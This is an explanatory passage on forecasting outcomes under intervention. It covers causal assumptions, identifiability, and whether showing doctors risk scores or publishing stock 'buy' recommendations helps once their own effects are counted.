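Most forecasts of this kind depend on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. Ge and colleagues list three standard ones. The first is that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome and that each treatment has only one version. Vaccination violates this assumption because it can protect unvaccinated people. Surgery may violate it if some surgeons are much better than others, because their operations would then be different versions of the treatment.

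The second assumption is that there is no hidden confounding. Kern and colleagues (2025) give the example of patients' socio-economic status. If richer patients are more likely to get a drug and also live longer for other reasons, the drug will look better than it is unless the records include patients' wealth or a proxy for it.

The third is positivity, which would fail if every asthma patient went to intensive care and none stayed at home.

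Kern and colleagues distinguish between an effect that can't be worked out from the available kind of data and one that is only hard to estimate. In the 2026 version of their review, Ge and colleagues call an effect identifiable if any two explanations that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data equally well must give the same value for it. If no asthma patients stayed at home, the effect of intensive care on them is not identifiable, and more records of the same kind won't help. The effects in the small stroke trial are identifiable, but 400 patients are too few to estimate them well.

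Zezulka and Genin also assume that reporting the forecast doesn't change what would happen under either option. They say this assumption could fail if doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital become complacent and provide worse care, or if a patient who overhears an alarming forecast responds less well to treatment.

They think these effects are usually small if the people who choose the treatment aren't the ones who provide it, and if staff keep the forecasts private or explain them sensitively. We can't assume either condition holds in medicine, because the same doctor often chooses and provides the treatment, and patients may want to know their risk. The experiments in which false genetic results changed people's exercise performance are a reason to test whether the effects are still small when patients see their own forecasts.

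Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that predictions under intervention require either data from large, high-quality randomised trials with detailed patient information or ordinary records in which hidden confounding is unlikely. Such data are harder to get than the records needed for an ordinary risk score.

The forecasts are also harder to test, because accuracy under the old treatment policy is the wrong standard. A randomised trial could test them for patients like B by treating 500 and leaving 500 untreated. If the forecasts are right, there should be about 45 strokes in the treated group and 75 in the untreated group.

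### Whether to show a score

A forecast can do harm even if it is accurate and the treatment works. Suppose the clinic would toss a coin between A and B if it had no information about them. What it shows its doctors then makes a large difference:

| What the doctors see | Who gets the place | Strokes prevented per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | A or B, by coin toss | 4 |
| Risk without treatment | A | 2 |
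| Risk with and without treatment | B | 6 |

Treatment helps both patients, but showing doctors only the patients' untreated risks leads to two more strokes per 100 pairs than showing nothing. The effect of showing a score therefore differs from the effect of treatment, and it depends on what doctors would have done without the score. A clinic that can offer only ordinary risk scores should not show them to these doctors, but one that can forecast outcomes with and without treatment should show those forecasts.

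Doctors may not respond as the clinic expects. McFowland points out that when a person makes the final decision, researchers also have to consider how a recommendation will affect that person. If doctors saw both forecasts for each patient but still chose A half the time because the 30 percent figure alarmed them, the forecasts would prevent four strokes per 100 pairs, no more than the coin toss.

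A cluster randomised trial can measure the effect of showing doctors the forecasts without estimating the effect of the treatment. A drug trial can't do this, because it doesn't test how doctors would use them. Even after a successful trial of the forecasts, the clinic would have to decide whether the benefit was worth the cost, and patients might have views about who should see their risk.

### Whether to issue a "buy"

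The same distinction applies to stock recommendations. Suppose an analyst thinks that a share trading at $20 is worth $22 and wants readers to make money. If a "buy" recommendation raises the price to $21, readers who buy at that price still pay a dollar less than the share is worth. If it raises the price to $23, they overpay by a dollar. The analyst should publish only if the recommendation will raise the price by less than $2.

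The relevant effect is the price rise caused by publishing a "buy" recommendation, not the whole rise that tends to follow one. An analyst who estimates this effect at 50 cents when it is really $1.50 is off by a dollar but still makes the right decision. If the estimate is $1.90 and the true effect is $2.10, the error is only 20 cents, but it leads the analyst to publish a recommendation that loses readers money.

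The decision also depends on what the analyst wants. An analyst who bought the shares at $20 and planned to sell them to readers would profit more if the price rose to $23 than if it rose to $21. That analyst could agree with an honest one about the effect of the recommendation and still make the opposite decision.

Most investors don't have to estimate their own effect on the price. Ge and colleagues note that a private investor's trades hardly move the market, so past prices are enough to work out what a different investment would have earned. Past prices are no longer enough when 100,000 people follow the same chatbot's advice to buy shares in a small company. Each of them can ignore their own effect on the price, but whoever decides what the chatbot recommends has to consider the combined effect of their orders.
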